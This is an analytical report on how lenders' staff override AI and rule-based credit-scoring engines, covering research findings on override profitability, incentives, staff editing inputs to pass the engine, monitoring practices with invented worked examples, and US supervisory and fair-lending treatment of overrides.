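The most detailed files come from a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, studied by Chen and colleagues. Loan officers made all its decisions until 2020, and an AI model alone made them from 2021 to mid-2023. Regulators then capped the company's interest rates at 24%, so the model could no longer offset high risks by charging more. Competition was also pushing the company to serve a wider range of business owners, for whom soft information probably matters more. The company hired experienced loan officers from other lenders and gave them the final decision.

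The model uses more than 20,000 variables. It recommends whether to lend and proposes an amount, interest rate and loan length, even when it recommends a denial. The company assigns each application to a loan officer at random. The officer meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who prepared the file, then decides and writes down the reasons.

Chen and colleagues analysed 18,490 credit lines that 24 officers approved in 2024.

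| Average per loan | AI model's terms | Loan officers' terms |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit (yuan) | 126,947 | 161,846 |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term (months) | 16.6 | 24.6 |
| Profit (yuan) | 12,109 (estimated) | 13,153 |

The model had recommended denying 61% of these loans, so most of them were low-side overrides. Among the US mortgages of 2018 and 2019, only about 3% of approved applications lacked an approving verdict. However, the 61% is a share of approved loans. The rate at which officers overrode recommended denials can't be calculated, because Chinese privacy rules stop the company from keeping records of the applicants it refuses.

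On average, officers' terms earned about 9% more than the estimate for the model's terms, but officers lowered profit on about 43% of the loans.

### Where the extra profit comes from

Chen and colleagues could not observe what the model's terms would have earned, so they estimated it. They assumed that a borrower with a lower credit limit would have borrowed proportionately less and been just as likely to default. For loans the model would have denied, they assumed the company would have lent the money to someone else at the previous month's average interest rate.

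An example from their appendix shows how much depends on these assumptions. The model recommended a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8%, and the officer approved 200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower drew 100,000, and the company earned 5,933 yuan. Because the model's limit was half the officer's, the researchers assumed that the borrower would have drawn only 50,000 under it and that the company would have earned 3,491 yuan. By this method, the officer's changes added 2,442 yuan in profit.

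But the borrower could have drawn the full 100,000 under the model's limit too. Doubling the estimate gives a profit of 6,982 yuan at the model's higher interest rate, so the officer's change would have cost the company about 1,050 yuan. The officer's apparent gain depends entirely on the assumption that a lower limit would have halved the borrowing.

In the whole sample too, differences in loan size alone explain 37% of the variation in officers' gains and losses, and adding interest rates, terms and overridden denials raises this only to 42%. Chen and colleagues defend their assumption by showing that borrowers with higher limits borrow about 0.9 yuan more for each extra yuan of credit. However, officers presumably give higher limits to people who want to borrow more, so this doesn't show how much the same borrower would have borrowed with a lower limit. The researchers also tried assuming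 that borrowers would draw the same amount whenever the model's limit allowed it. This weakened many of their other results, and they don't report whether the average gain remained.

Liu, whose simulated rule outperformed Chinese loan officers in an earlier study, discussed Chen and colleagues' paper and objected most strongly to its assumption about default. The worst thing an officer can do is lend someone more than they can repay. If a larger loan causes a default, the method assumes that the smaller loan the model recommended would also have defaulted, which hides much of the damage. This assumption also implies that the model's choice of terms does nothing to reduce default, although assessing risk is one of the model's main purposes.

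Chen and colleagues found similar patterns when they kept only the 15,513 loans that did not default, but that check excludes the defaults that worry Liu. A better defence is that defaults rarely cost this lender its principal. It counts a borrower as in default once a payment is more than 10 days late, and it usually recovers the money by visiting the borrower, contacting relatives or suing, though the profit formula leaves out the cost of doing so. Increasing loan sizes would be much riskier at a lender that loses most of the principal when a borrower defaults.

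The average gain is therefore weak evidence that the officers beat the model. Comparisons between kinds of loan are somewhat more useful, because errors in the estimated profit should partly cancel. The table shows how much each circumstance raised or lowered an officer's contribution to profit, in percentage points of the amount lent. Figures in brackets are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

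| | Share of loans | All of 2024 | January–June | July–December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer wrote a long comment | 25% | +0.37 | (+0.26) | +0.48 |
| Comment on business prospects | 14% | +0.22 | (+0.02) | +0.47 |
| Comment on family support | 13% | +0.46 | (+0.20) | +0.79 |
| Comment explaining a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15% | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.48 |
| Client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34% | +0.22 | +0.27 | (+0.15) |
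| Officer and borrower from the same province | 5% | −1.00 | −1.57 | (−0.31) |
| File prepared in a remote area | 13% | −0.60 | −0.88 | (−0.20) |
| Officer behind on approvals | 41% | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Borrower had loans elsewhere | 38% | −1.47 | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Officer asked for documents the AI had processed | 18% | −0.48 | −0.35 | −0.74 |
| Approval at peak hours | 26% | −0.23 | (0.00) | −0.60 |
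| Approval around a public holiday | 5% | −0.39 | (−0.22) | −0.85 |

### Information the engine lacks

Of the kinds of soft information in officers' comments, family support was associated with the largest gain, about 460 yuan in extra profit per 100,000 yuan lent. One officer noted that a client's two daughters had little debt and were willing to support the business. Another explained that a borrower's debts had risen because of a home renovation that was now finished.

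These comments are also justifications, though. An officer who approves a loan the model rejected has to defend the decision in writing, and will naturally mention whatever favours the borrower. Liu pointed out that the sample also excludes every case where an officer learned something discouraging and refused the loan. If officers approve only when they think they have favourable information, the results probably overstate how much that information is worth.

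Staff at German lenders describe similar cases. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 19 experts on consumer lending, ten of whom worked for lenders. The engines they described use fixed rules and return a green, yellow or red light. A yellow light sends the application to a risk analyst, who decides it largely independently. Staff can also override a green or red light, or bypass the engine and process the application by hand.

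One adviser described a man who had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension began. The payment would easily cover the gap, but the engine assessed him as an applicant with no income. Another interviewee recalled a home loan for parents on parental leave, which a colleague had processed manually. These facts are not especially hard to record, and a lender could add a field for severance pay. Some of what looks like human insight into borrowers is therefore staff making up for a badly designed form.

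The interviews show that staff see these overrides as part of their job, and the risk analysts had explicit authority to make them. But interviews can't show how often such cases arise or whether the borrowers repaid, and people tend to remember the overrides they are proud of.

Human review can also uncover risks an algorithm missed. In *Second Opinions*, Woo, Kim and Ryu (2026) studied consumer loans made by LendingClub between 2007 and 2020. After the company's model set an interest rate, staff reviewed some borrowers, including a group chosen at random. Among borrowers with identical recorded credit profiles, those whom staff reviewed paid significantly higher rates. The increases helped predict default even after accounting for the model's rate.

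Higher rates can themselves cause defaults, so Woo and colleagues used a 2016 disruption to LendingClub's funding to separate this effect from the reviewers' ability to spot risk. They concluded that spotting risk was the main reason, and argue that reviewers processed the same information differently from the model. Alternatively, the review may have produced new information, such as a document that contradicted the applicant's stated income, which would make it more like the checks that lead to many high-side overrides in mortgages. *Second Opinions* also allows that a reviewer who is unsure about the model's recommendation may raise the rate out of caution, without having found anything wrong.

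### Pay, targets and personal ties

The Chinese officers contributed about 1,000 yuan less per 100,000 lent when the borrower came from their own province. Chen and colleagues infer that the officers were too lenient, because their contribution should have risen if a shared background had helped them learn more about the borrower. However, coming from the same province is a rough measure of a personal tie, and it applied to only 5% of the loans.

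Targets affected many more loans. The company displays each officer's progress on a large screen in the meeting room. Chen and colleagues counted officers as behind if they had approved fewer loans so far that day than the median officer had by the same time in the previous week. Officers who were behind contributed about 700 yuan less per 100,000 lent.

Until July 2024, the company did not explicitly consider loan quality when it evaluated its officers. It then began giving equal weight to the number of loans they approved and the default rate on their loans from the previous 12 months. After the change, the harm associated with shared origins and remote areas shrank and was no longer statistically significant, and comments about family support were associated with larger gains than before. But the harm associated with being behind on approvals grew, perhaps because the number of approvals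 still made up half of the evaluation.

Officers also did worse under the new system at peak hours and with borrowers who had other loans. Chen and colleagues suggest that making officers responsible for quality made them rely less on the model and tired them more. This is hard to confirm because the change applied to every officer at once, leaving no comparison group, and because the company separated the department that approves loans from the one that finds customers around the same time. The sample also includes only loans on which all borrowing had already fallen due, which probably excludes many longer loans from late 2024.

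An experiment on pay provides better evidence that incentives matter. Agarwal and Ben-David (2013), in *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?*, studied a large bank that moved some of its small-business loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on volume. The change raised the rate at which they made loans by 31%, the size of the loans by 15% and the likelihood of default by 28%. The experiment shows how officers use their discretion when paid for volume, though it did not involve overrides of an underwriting engine.

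Incentives can also make people stricter. Harding and Vasconcelos (2022), in *Managers Versus Machines*, examined 37,449 risk ratings of business borrowers at a large US commercial bank. A scorecard rated each borrower from 1 (safest) to 15 (riskiest), and a manager could change the rating before the bank used it in lending decisions. The bank judged its loan officers by how many deals they made, but judged these managers by how much risk they took on. When managers changed a rating, they usually made it worse. For example, among borrowers the scorecard rated 9, managers moved 3,133 ratings to 10 or 11 and 1,304 to 7 or 8.

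The German interviewees described the same two pressures. Staff take more risks if a bonus depends on the amount they lend, and fewer if it depends on the accuracy of their forecasts. They may also stick to the engine's verdict if they fear serious consequences for a single mistake. A low override rate can therefore mean that staff trust the engine or are afraid to disagree with it.

### Habit, fatigue and misplaced confidence

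In the Chinese files, officers did worst relative to the model when the borrower already had loans from other institutions. The company's screen tags these borrowers, and Chen and colleagues argue that officers should know the model is better at such complicated cases. They attribute the losses to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on software even when it performs better. One officer told them that people with more than ten years of experience had better judgement than the model.

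This evidence is indirect, because having other loans is a fact about the borrower, not the officer's attitude. Asking for documents that the model had already processed is closer to a sign of distrust, but it could also mean that something in the file looked wrong. The effect of these requests was no longer statistically significant when the researchers considered all the circumstances together. Even combined with the month, the industry and the individual officer, the circumstances in the table explained only about 3% of the variation in officers' gains and losses.

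Tiredness and distraction seem to affect how well people use soft information. *Making Sense of Soft Information* (Campbell, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman, 2018) studied a US credit union with about 140,000 members. The credit union's guidelines recommend rejecting applicants with a credit score below 620 or a debt-to-income ratio above 45%, but loan officers can override them. The researchers measured soft information by counting words in staff notes about topics such as a borrower's family, job and feelings, as a share of all words written in the 45 days before the loan.

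Loans with more soft information in the notes generally performed better, but the relationship reversed when officers were likely to be distracted. On busy days, a one-standard-deviation increase in soft information raised the probability of delinquency by about 13% of its average. Before a weekend, the same increase raised the probability that the credit union would write off the loan by 36% of its average, compared with using no soft information.

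Soft information also led to worse loans when the officer had previously worked in sales, and when the officer and borrower were both men. Campbell and colleagues suggest that former salespeople notice good news more readily, and that men find other men's accounts more credible. Experience at the credit union reduced the effect of distraction, but not that of a sales background or shared gender.

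Loan officers don't seem to notice these lapses. They relied on soft information about as much as usual even in the conditions that led them to misread it, and they didn't charge higher rates to compensate. The conditions didn't affect how they used credit scores and debt-to-income ratios. Officers may also have handled different kinds of borrower on different days, but the results generally held in a much smaller sample of loans that the call centre assigned at random.

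Campbell and colleagues examined all of the credit union's loans, not just overrides, but their results suggest a limit to how far soft information can justify an override. An officer may learn something true and relevant about a borrower and still draw the wrong conclusion from it, for example when working late on a Friday.

Rules of thumb are another form of habit. A German adviser complained that a colleague in the credit department might refuse a sound applicant because the bank had once had a default in the same industry. A financial researcher had heard a lender's representative say that the bank would reject even a promising application if the employee had a bad gut feeling about it. Many interviewees also misunderstood the software. Staff who used the rule-based engines often called them AI, and some overestimated what the engines could do.

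Harding and Vasconcelos tested how predictable human judgement is. They trained a random forest, an algorithm that combines the votes of hundreds of decision trees, to predict managers' final ratings. It matched those ratings almost 96% of the time, and about 95% of the time without the scorecard's rating. Adding descriptive information, such as assessments of the borrower's management, to the scorecard and financial data improved accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points.

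The result suggests that most of the managers' changes followed regular patterns in the bank's data. If managers had often relied on unrecorded knowledge about a company, an algorithm without that knowledge should have made more mistakes. Managers also became easier to predict, with accuracy rising from 91% in 2010 to 96% in 2018. They may have used less discretion over time, or the scorecard may have improved.

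The high accuracy may also reflect repetition. The data covered only 4,414 of the bank's customers, with more than eight ratings each on average. An algorithm could do well by recognising a company and repeating the last rating a manager gave it. In that case, the algorithm could have been copying real insight from the manager's original judgement.

The study shows that a machine could imitate the managers, but that doesn't mean the managers were right, because an algorithm trained to copy people would also copy their mistakes. The data contained only 359 defaults, and Harding and Vasconcelos chose not to test the managers' ratings against them.

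### Changing the inputs instead of the verdict

In each of these cases, staff openly depart from what the software recommends. They can also change the information they enter until the software approves. The software's verdict and the lender's decision then agree, so the lender's records show no override.

Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, found extensive evidence of this at a large European bank. Their data covered 242,011 consumer loan applications from May 2008 to June 2010. The bank's engine rated each application from 1 (best) to 24 (worst) and automatically rejected any application rated worse than a cutoff. Loan officers could not override a rejection or add soft information, but they could edit the figures and request a new rating as often as they liked.

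Officers earned a bonus of up to 25% of their salary, based on the volume and terms of their loans but not on defaults. The average fee for making a loan was about 20 times the extra fee for improving a borrower's rating by one step. Officers therefore had a strong reason to get a narrowly failed application to pass, but little reason to improve one that had already passed.

The bank's official systems kept only the last attempt for each application. A separate risk-management system stored every attempt, but loan officers generally did not know this. One officer entered a €4,000 loan application from a customer with a monthly income of €1,900 and debts of €23,000. It received a rating of 12, one step too low to pass. The officer raised the income to €1,950 and cut the debts to €10,000, and the application passed. The officer then changed the debts to €19,000, and the application failed again.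 The officer changed them back to €10,000 and made the loan.

Officers made an average of 1.83 attempts per application, but more when the first attempt narrowly failed. Until the end of 2008, the worst acceptable rating was 14. Officers averaged 2.09 attempts on applications first rated 14 and 3.23 on those first rated 15. In January 2009 the bank tightened the cutoff to 11 but left officers' sales targets unchanged. The jump moved to the new cutoff, with an average of 1.93 attempts on applications first rated 11 and 2.76 on those first rated 12.

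Many new attempts may have just corrected mistakes. To test this, Berg and colleagues compared loans with the same final rating. If the changes had made the information more accurate, loans that took several attempts should have performed about as well as the others. The table shows the 12-month default rate for loans that only just passed.

| | One or two attempts | More than two attempts |
|---|---|---|
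| Final rating of 14, before January 2009 | 7.09% | 12.15% |
| Final rating of 11, from January 2009 | 7.83% | 10.11% |

The difference was statistically significant only for loans at the cutoff, where extra attempts could turn a rejection into an approval. The engine's first rating predicted default, but the improvement from the first rating to the last did not. Borrowers also defaulted more often when officers had made their attempts in quick succession, or when officers had reduced the borrower's recorded debts or expenses. It is easier to leave out a debt than to invent income, because income has to be documented.

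Some of these officers may not have lied. An officer who rechecks only the applications that fail, and makes only accurate corrections, will remove errors that hurt applicants but leave errors that help them. The loans that end up just inside the cutoff will therefore still be riskier than their ratings suggest. But that can't explain cases like the €4,000 loan, in which the officer replaced a higher debt figure with a lower one after seeing the result.

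The published version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), describes the manipulation as widespread. Officers with poor sales manipulated ratings more towards the end of the year. The researchers estimate that the loan officers' incentives reduced the bank's return on equity, its profit relative to shareholders' money, by 1.5 percentage points.

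### Why the recorded override rate stays low

The European bank's official override rate was zero because its system did not permit overrides. Such a figure can be misleading. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications and its engine initially rejects 100. Staff rework 30 of the rejected applications until the engine approves them, and the lender follows every final verdict. Its records show 930 approvals, 70 denials and no overrides, even though staff reversed 30% of the engine's initial rejections.

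Honest resubmissions also reduce the recorded rate. If an underwriter finds that an applicant earns less than the file states, the lender may rerun the engine with the correct income before deciding. If the engine no longer approves the applicant, the denial matches the verdict. A lender that denied the same applicant without rerunning the engine would record a high-side override. Two lenders can therefore make the same decisions but report different override rates if one resubmits more often.

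If US mortgage lenders report the verdict from their last submission, the 2.5% rate of low-side overrides in their data omits every application that staff edited into an approval, whether the changes were honest or not. Nobody knows how many such applications there are, but false inputs have been a problem in mortgages. Berg and colleagues cite misrepresented debt-to-income ratios in mortgages that lenders had bundled and sold to investors as an example of the same kind of manipulation. Fannie Mae also used to restrict high debt-to-income ratios because of false or incomplete records.

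US mortgage loan officers often earn more when a loan closes, and they can change a verdict by altering the inputs even if they have no authority to override it. Banning low-side overrides may make this more tempting. The European study can't show whether it does, because the bank never allowed overrides during the period studied.

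## How lenders track and limit overrides

Bank supervisors, consultants and software vendors generally accept some overrides and advise lenders to track each one from the decision until the loan's outcome is known. They offer little evidence on how many lenders follow this advice or how well it works.

### Authority, reason codes and second review

Lenders first have to decide who may override. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Overrides and Second-Review Process* (2003) includes a short statement by Kevin Stein of the California Reinvestment Committee, a coalition of community groups, arguing that only a few senior staff should have this power. The more people who can override, the more likely similar applicants are to get different answers. Asurity's *Five Ways to Manage Exceptions and Overrides for Risk Mitigation* (2023), by a former Federal Reserve examiner, recommends limiting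 each loan officer's power to grant exceptions, just as lenders limit the power to approve loans, and capping the number of exceptions per loan.

When only senior staff can approve overrides, they may lack the soft information that the loan officer got from speaking to the borrower, because they see only what the officer wrote down. But this arrangement also takes the decision away from someone whose pay may depend on making the loan.

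Whoever approves the override then records a reason, usually as a code from a fixed list. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal supervisor, divides overrides into three kinds in *Credit Scoring Models* (1997). An informational override is based on a fact that the score leaves out, such as large deposits at the bank. A policy override applies a special rule to some type of application, and an intuitive override is based on gut feeling. Another federal supervisor, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), uses the same categories in a chapter dated 2007 of its *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2024).

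Each kind of override calls for a different response. If borrowers approved through informational overrides repay well, the lender can try adding the missing fact to its model. The lender should count policy overrides, which include overlays, separately so that staff don't look more independent than they are. Intuitive overrides need the closest follow-up, since the lender has little else to judge them by.

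*Model Management Best Practices*, a guide from the credit-scoring company FICO, tells lenders to eliminate override codes such as "general" and "miscellaneous". Suppose staff file 100 approvals under "other". Half are based on verified savings, and 4% of those borrowers default. The rest are based on hunches, and 16% of those borrowers default. The lender sees a 10% default rate for "other", which describes neither group, and can't tell which practice to stop. It also can't check whether two applicants who gave the same explanation got the same decision. A separate code for approvals based on gut feeling would be more useful than "other".

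The code also has to stay on the loan. The FDIC tells its examiners to check whether lenders drop or change codes in ways that make overrides harder to track. If staff remove a "missing payslips" code once the payslips arrive, the code will remain only on loans to borrowers who never provided them, and such overrides will look riskier than they were on the day of the decision. Even a permanent, specific code may record only the reason that was easiest to defend, so Asurity recommends periodically checking whether the documents in a sample of files support the code.

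Some lenders add a second review. Michael LaCour-Little of Wells Fargo Home Mortgage, another contributor to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco collection, described how reviewers typically take applications that failed the score and look for strengths not reflected in it. This review does not cover high-side overrides, in which staff refuse applicants despite an approving verdict, even though these were the more common kind of override in the US mortgage data.

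At Fifth Third Bank, a committee met every week to re-examine all mortgage denials involving minority applicants, whatever the reason for the denial. Its members included the manager of the mortgage business and staff from compliance and community affairs. Chris Aldridge, a vice president at the bank, reported that its denial rate for Black applicants in its home market was 25% below the overall rate in the HMDA data. The bank also had lending targets for underserved areas and a large training programme, so the figure doesn't show what the review achieved. A review of denials alone also can't show whether a White applicant with a similar file got an exception.

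Stein complained that many second reviews merely confirm the original refusal. Lenders can at least record how often reviewers change the outcome. If reviewers almost never change it, either the first decisions are very good or the reviews are cursory, and someone will have to read the files to find out which.

### Where the 5% and 10% limits come from

A reader of Compliance Action (1999), a newsletter for bank compliance staff, had heard that examiners look for discrimination once a lender overrides more than 10% of its scores. The newsletter replied that this was the rumour, at least about the OCC's examiners, but that the written examination procedures didn't contain it. It advised lenders to begin an internal audit at 5% or even less, to catch problems early.

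In its 1997 guidance, the OCC told banks to set their own maximum override rate but gave no number. It said that the manuals sold with scoring models recommend a level, and that a reasonable rate depends on the product, the role of the model and how recently the bank moved away from manual decisions. The FDIC's credit-card manual gives no number either. The OCC rescinded the 1997 guidance in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the FDIC, sets no prescriptive requirements. None of these documents requires a 5% or 10% limit, so a lender that adopts one is choosing a management target.

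An override limit also means little unless the lender specifies the denominator. Suppose a hypothetical lender receives 10,000 applications, of which 6,000 score at or above its cutoff and 4,000 score below. Staff deny 480 of the first group and approve 200 of the second.

| Measure | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| High-side override rate | 480 / 6,000 | 8% |
| Low-side override rate | 200 / 4,000 | 5% |
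| All overrides, as a share of all applications | 680 / 10,000 | 6.8% |
| Low-side overrides, as a share of all applications | 200 / 10,000 | 2% |

The OCC recommended the first two measures for judging a scorecard's reliability. Under the last measure, this lender could approve 500 applicants who scored below the cutoff, one in eight of everyone who scored below it, and still report a rate of 5%.

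Lenders can also lower their reported override rate by using a band of scores instead of a single cutoff and not counting overrides within the band. The OCC gave the example of a bank that sends applications scoring from 190 to 210 to an analyst and leaves them out of its override count. Suppose 1,000 of the invented lender's 4,000 low scorers fall in such a band, and staff approve 140 of them, along with 60 of the 3,000 below it. The low-side override rate is 2% if the lender leaves out the band, but 5% if it uses the top of the band as the cutoff. The OCC considered the exclusion inappropriate and wanted banks to use the top of the band, partly because overrides within it show how well the scorecard works for marginal applicants.

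Override limits designed for scorecards work poorly for mortgage engines. The 40% low-side override rate among US mortgage lenders in 2018 and 2019 would exceed every limit mentioned here, but many of those files had a "refer" result. Stanley Longhofer, an economist at Wichita State University, argued in the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco collection that "override" is the wrong word in mortgage lending, because the engine only separates clear cases from those that need human review.

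### Reading a high rate or a low one

The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* warns that a high volume of overrides is equivalent to having no cutoff. A high rate can have several causes. LaCour-Little thought it may mean the score omits important risk factors and needs redeveloping. The introduction to the San Francisco collection suggested a mismatch between the score and the lender's own credit policy. Compliance Action pointed to the single loan officer who believes he or she knows better than the system.

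Reason codes and repayment records can help a lender work out why its officers override the model. If officers throughout the lender override for the same informational reason and the loans repay, the model is probably missing something. High-side overrides that cluster in one product under a policy code suggest that the lender's rules are stricter than its cutoff, and it might do better to raise the cutoff. Overrides concentrated in one branch or officer, with vague reasons and bad repayment, suggest poor discipline.

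Some increases in overrides are temporary. The OCC expected more overrides while a bank's staff learned to trust a new system, but wanted banks to phase out any they could not show to be effective. According to a comment in American Banker's *OCC Bulletin Cautions Bankers About Applying Credit Scoring Models*, a push for growth in one type of lending can also be a legitimate reason for an increase, provided that the lender treats applicants equally.

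A very low override rate is harder to interpret, because a good model is only one possible cause. Staff may defer to the engine because they fear blame for a mistake, as some of the German interviewees described. The rules may be so loose that loans rarely need exceptions, which is why the FDIC lists extremely low exception volumes as a warning sign alongside high ones. Dan Immergluck, a researcher at Grand Valley State University, pointed out in the San Francisco collection that a lender may have few or no overrides of its own because it leaves them to outside brokers. Staff may also be editing the inputs, as at the European bank whose official override rate was zero.

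A strict limit on overrides can itself give officers a reason to raise applicants' scores. An officer who has used up the month's allowance and then has a sound applicant just below the cutoff must refuse the loan, wait until next month or find a way to raise the score. Officers are less likely to raise scores if exceeding the limit triggers an investigation than if the limit blocks further overrides.

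### A monitoring report, worked through

The OCC suggested that high-volume banks report on their models quarterly, if not monthly, while small banks might need 6 to 12 months to collect enough loans. It also noted that borrowers' creditworthiness may not become apparent until 18 to 24 months after the loan. A monthly report therefore has to combine that month's override rates with the performance of loans made about two years earlier.

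Here is such a report on the invented lender's low-side overrides, once enough time has passed.

| Invented monitoring report | |
|---|---|
| Applications below the cutoff | 4,000 |
| Approved by override | 200 (5%) |
| Defaults among the 200 | 16 (8%) |
| Defaults the score predicted for the same 200 | 24 (12%) |
| Break-even default rate | 9.1% |

The overrides initially looked successful. The borrowers defaulted less often than their scores predicted, so staff seem to have known something that the scores didn't capture. Their default rate was also below the break-even rate, so the loans seem to have made money.

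But 16 defaults is a small number. The 95% confidence interval for the default rate runs from about 5% to 13%, which includes both the 12% the score predicted and the break-even rate of 9.1%. If the true risk were 12%, the lender would see 16 or fewer defaults about one time in 20, which suggests but doesn't prove that staff chose well. If the true risk were 9.1%, it would see 16 or fewer about one time in three, so the evidence that the loans were profitable is much weaker.

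Suppose each repaid loan earns $1,000 and each default loses $10,000, which gives the 9.1% break-even rate. The 184 repaid loans earned $184,000 and the 16 defaults lost $160,000, for a profit of $24,000. If three more of these loans had defaulted, the lender would have lost money. The confidence interval ranges from a profit of about $90,000 to a loss of about $86,000. If the default rate stayed at 8%, the lender would need around 2,500 overrides for the interval to exclude break-even.

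The score's 12% prediction may also be too high for everyone, perhaps because the economy has improved since the lender built the model, and a larger sample would not solve that problem. The OCC noted that a score can continue to rank applicants correctly while the default rate at every score shifts. The lender should also check applicants just above the cutoff. If they too defaulted at only two-thirds of the predicted rate, the staff who chose the 200 did not improve on the score's ranking.

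FICO instead proposes testing whether low-side overrides perform at least as well as the accounts just above the cutoff. If 7% of those accounts default, the 200 overrides fail this test, even though they may be profitable. FICO adds that effective high-side overrides make the test even harder to pass because they improve the group just above the cutoff.

Compliance Action suggested a cruder check, looking at the loans in collection. It argued that if a disproportionate number are low-side overrides, the lender has concrete evidence that the system works and the loan officer's judgment doesn't. That conclusion is hasty, because these borrowers had low scores, so more of them should end up in collection than average even if the officer chose them well and priced the loans to make a profit.

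### Checks by officer, branch and applicant group

Compliance Action advised lenders to break down overrides by branch and by officer. These breakdowns are useful for tracking how often people override, but they are a poor measure of how good the overrides are.

Suppose one officer made 20 of the 200 overrides and two of those borrowers defaulted, a rate of 10%. The confidence interval runs from about 3% to 30%, so the officer's judgment could be very good or very bad. A record with no defaults wouldn't be conclusive either, because even if each of the 20 borrowers had the 12% risk that the score predicted, there would be about an 8% chance that none defaulted.

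Comparing officers makes the problem worse. If ten officers each made 20 overrides, all with a true default rate of 8%, there would be almost a 90% chance that at least one officer had no defaults and about an even chance that at least one had four or more. A manager who promoted the officer with no defaults and disciplined the one with four or more would be acting on differences due to chance.

Override rates give much clearer signals because every application below the cutoff counts, including those that staff refused. If each of the ten officers handled 400 such applications, the average officer would override 20, and chance alone would rarely take anyone much above 30, so an officer with 40 would stand out. The next step is to read that officer's files, since the officer may handle a product or branch with unusual applicants.

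Lenders can also compare override rates across applicant groups. Suppose 3,000 of the 4,000 applicants below the cutoff were White and 1,000 were Black, and staff approved 165 of the White applicants (5.5%) and 35 of the Black applicants (3.5%). A gap that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time, so the lender could detect it long before knowing whether any of the loans were profitable. The lender would still have to compare applicants with similar scores, because one group may have more people just below the cutoff.

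Asurity advises lenders to test high-side and low-side overrides separately, because a group that gets fewer favourable overrides and more unfavourable ones may have the same total rate as everyone else. It considers a concentration of high-side overrides in a protected group especially risky, because the lender is refusing people whom its own policy would approve. Asurity also recommends comparing the average size of exceptions, as well as their frequency, where staff can change interest rates or fees.

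### Approving some denials at random

The monitoring report can't show whether the 480 high-side overrides were right because their outcomes are missing, and better record-keeping would not help.

FICO suggests that a lender with many high-side overrides approve a small portion of those applicants and track how they repay. For a fair test, the lender should choose them at random. If underwriters chose, they would pick the applicants who worried them least, and the results would make the remaining refusals look more mistaken than they were.

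The software selects, say, one in ten denied files for approval, but only after the underwriter has decided to deny the application and recorded the reason. Underwriters who knew in advance which files would be approved might judge them differently. The lender should leave out files where a loan would be unlawful, fraudulent or based on income that failed verification, because those denials don't depend on the underwriter's judgement of risk.

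Suppose all 480 high-side overrides in the example were matters of judgement. The lender approves 48 at random, and two default, or about 4%. That is well below the break-even rate, but the confidence interval runs from about 1% to 14%. If the lender did this in each of five periods and got the same rate, 10 of 240 loans would default and the interval would narrow to roughly 2% to 7.5%. The lender could then conclude that these overrides were losing money. At the same profit and loss per loan as before, refusing 480 such applicants would cost it about $260,000.

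The FDIC calls lending to people whom a bank would otherwise reject, just to improve a model, cost-prohibitive and potentially detrimental. It describes the usual substitute, reject inference, in which the modeller makes assumptions about how refused applicants would have repaid. But the FDIC is discussing rejected applicants in general, while the people in this test have passed the score. The lender's own model rates them as acceptable risks, so the test costs little if the model is right. The objection is stronger for mortgages, where a single default is expensive and the borrower can lose their home. The test is much safer with low-limit credit cards.

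The lender could get similar evidence by randomly exempting some approved files from discretionary review. It would then compare all the loans in that group with those that passed review, to see whether review removed enough bad loans to justify the good ones it also removed.

### Checks for repeated submissions

All these controls rely on the recorded verdict, so they fail if staff have changed the inputs to get it. The FDIC mentions detecting duplicate applications as a way to prevent fraud by applicants. Lenders can also use this idea to check their own staff, by keeping every submission with the time, the user and the figures that changed.

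The warning signs include those Berg and colleagues found at the European bank, such as extra attempts on applications that narrowly fail. Some of these attempts will be honest corrections, so the lender should check whether a new document supports each change. Rechecking a sample of narrow passes would also catch errors that helped applicants.

Help given before the first submission is harder to detect. The OCC warned that unequal treatment can arise when staff help one applicant but not another improve their qualifications, or describe credit information subjectively before entering it. A submission log would show a single attempt in both cases. To detect the unequal treatment, someone would have to compare the entries with the original documents or ask applicants what help they received.

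Lenders could account for later attempts in their monitoring reports by calculating the low-side rate from the first verdict as well as the last. If the two rates were far apart, managers would know to check the files that staff had reworked.

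## How supervisors and courts treat overrides

An override is a legal risk because it adds personal judgement to a process that otherwise follows a formula. If a lender relies on scores alone and prepares every file in the same way, different results for two applicants with different scores are not a sign of discrimination, because the applicants are not in the same position. Once staff approve some people below the cutoff, the lender must be able to explain why others with similar scores did not get the same exception. The comparison is easy to make because the lender's files contain each applicant's score, the decision and usually a reason.

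In the United States, two federal laws forbid disparate treatment in lending. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers home loans, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 covers all credit, including business loans. According to the OCC's *Fair Lending* (2023), a handbook for its examiners, showing disparate treatment does not require proof that the lender was prejudiced or consciously wished to discriminate. An unexplained difference in treatment can itself be evidence of intent.

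The OCC considers disparate treatment more likely among applicants who are neither clearly qualified nor clearly unqualified, the group for which lenders also have the most reason to make exceptions. The two fair lending laws don't require a lender to look for strengths that might offset a borderline applicant's weaknesses, but a lender that does this for some applicants must do it for others regardless of race.

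### What examiners look for

Supervisors examine overrides both to prevent bad loans and to detect unequal treatment. In its credit-card manual, which deals mainly with bad loans, the FDIC tells examiners to review the number and types of overrides, verify that managers read the override reports and track performance, and determine whether overrides have affected the quality of the bank's loans. A bank could pass all of these checks while giving most of its exceptions to White applicants, as long as those borrowers repaid.

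The OCC's 1997 credit scoring guidance warned banks that fair lending examiners would "focus particularly on overrides" and might compare overridden files with those of similar applicants from another group.

The *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures* (2009), which the federal bank regulators issued jointly, give more detailed instructions. The OCC includes them in its handbook with some additions. Examiners collect the bank's criteria for overrides, the names of those authorized to make them, any guidance to staff, and the number of high-side and low-side overrides of each type. They also look for signs that staff have broad discretion, such as a long list of acceptable reasons with no indication of which matter most, or frequent use of "other" as a reason.

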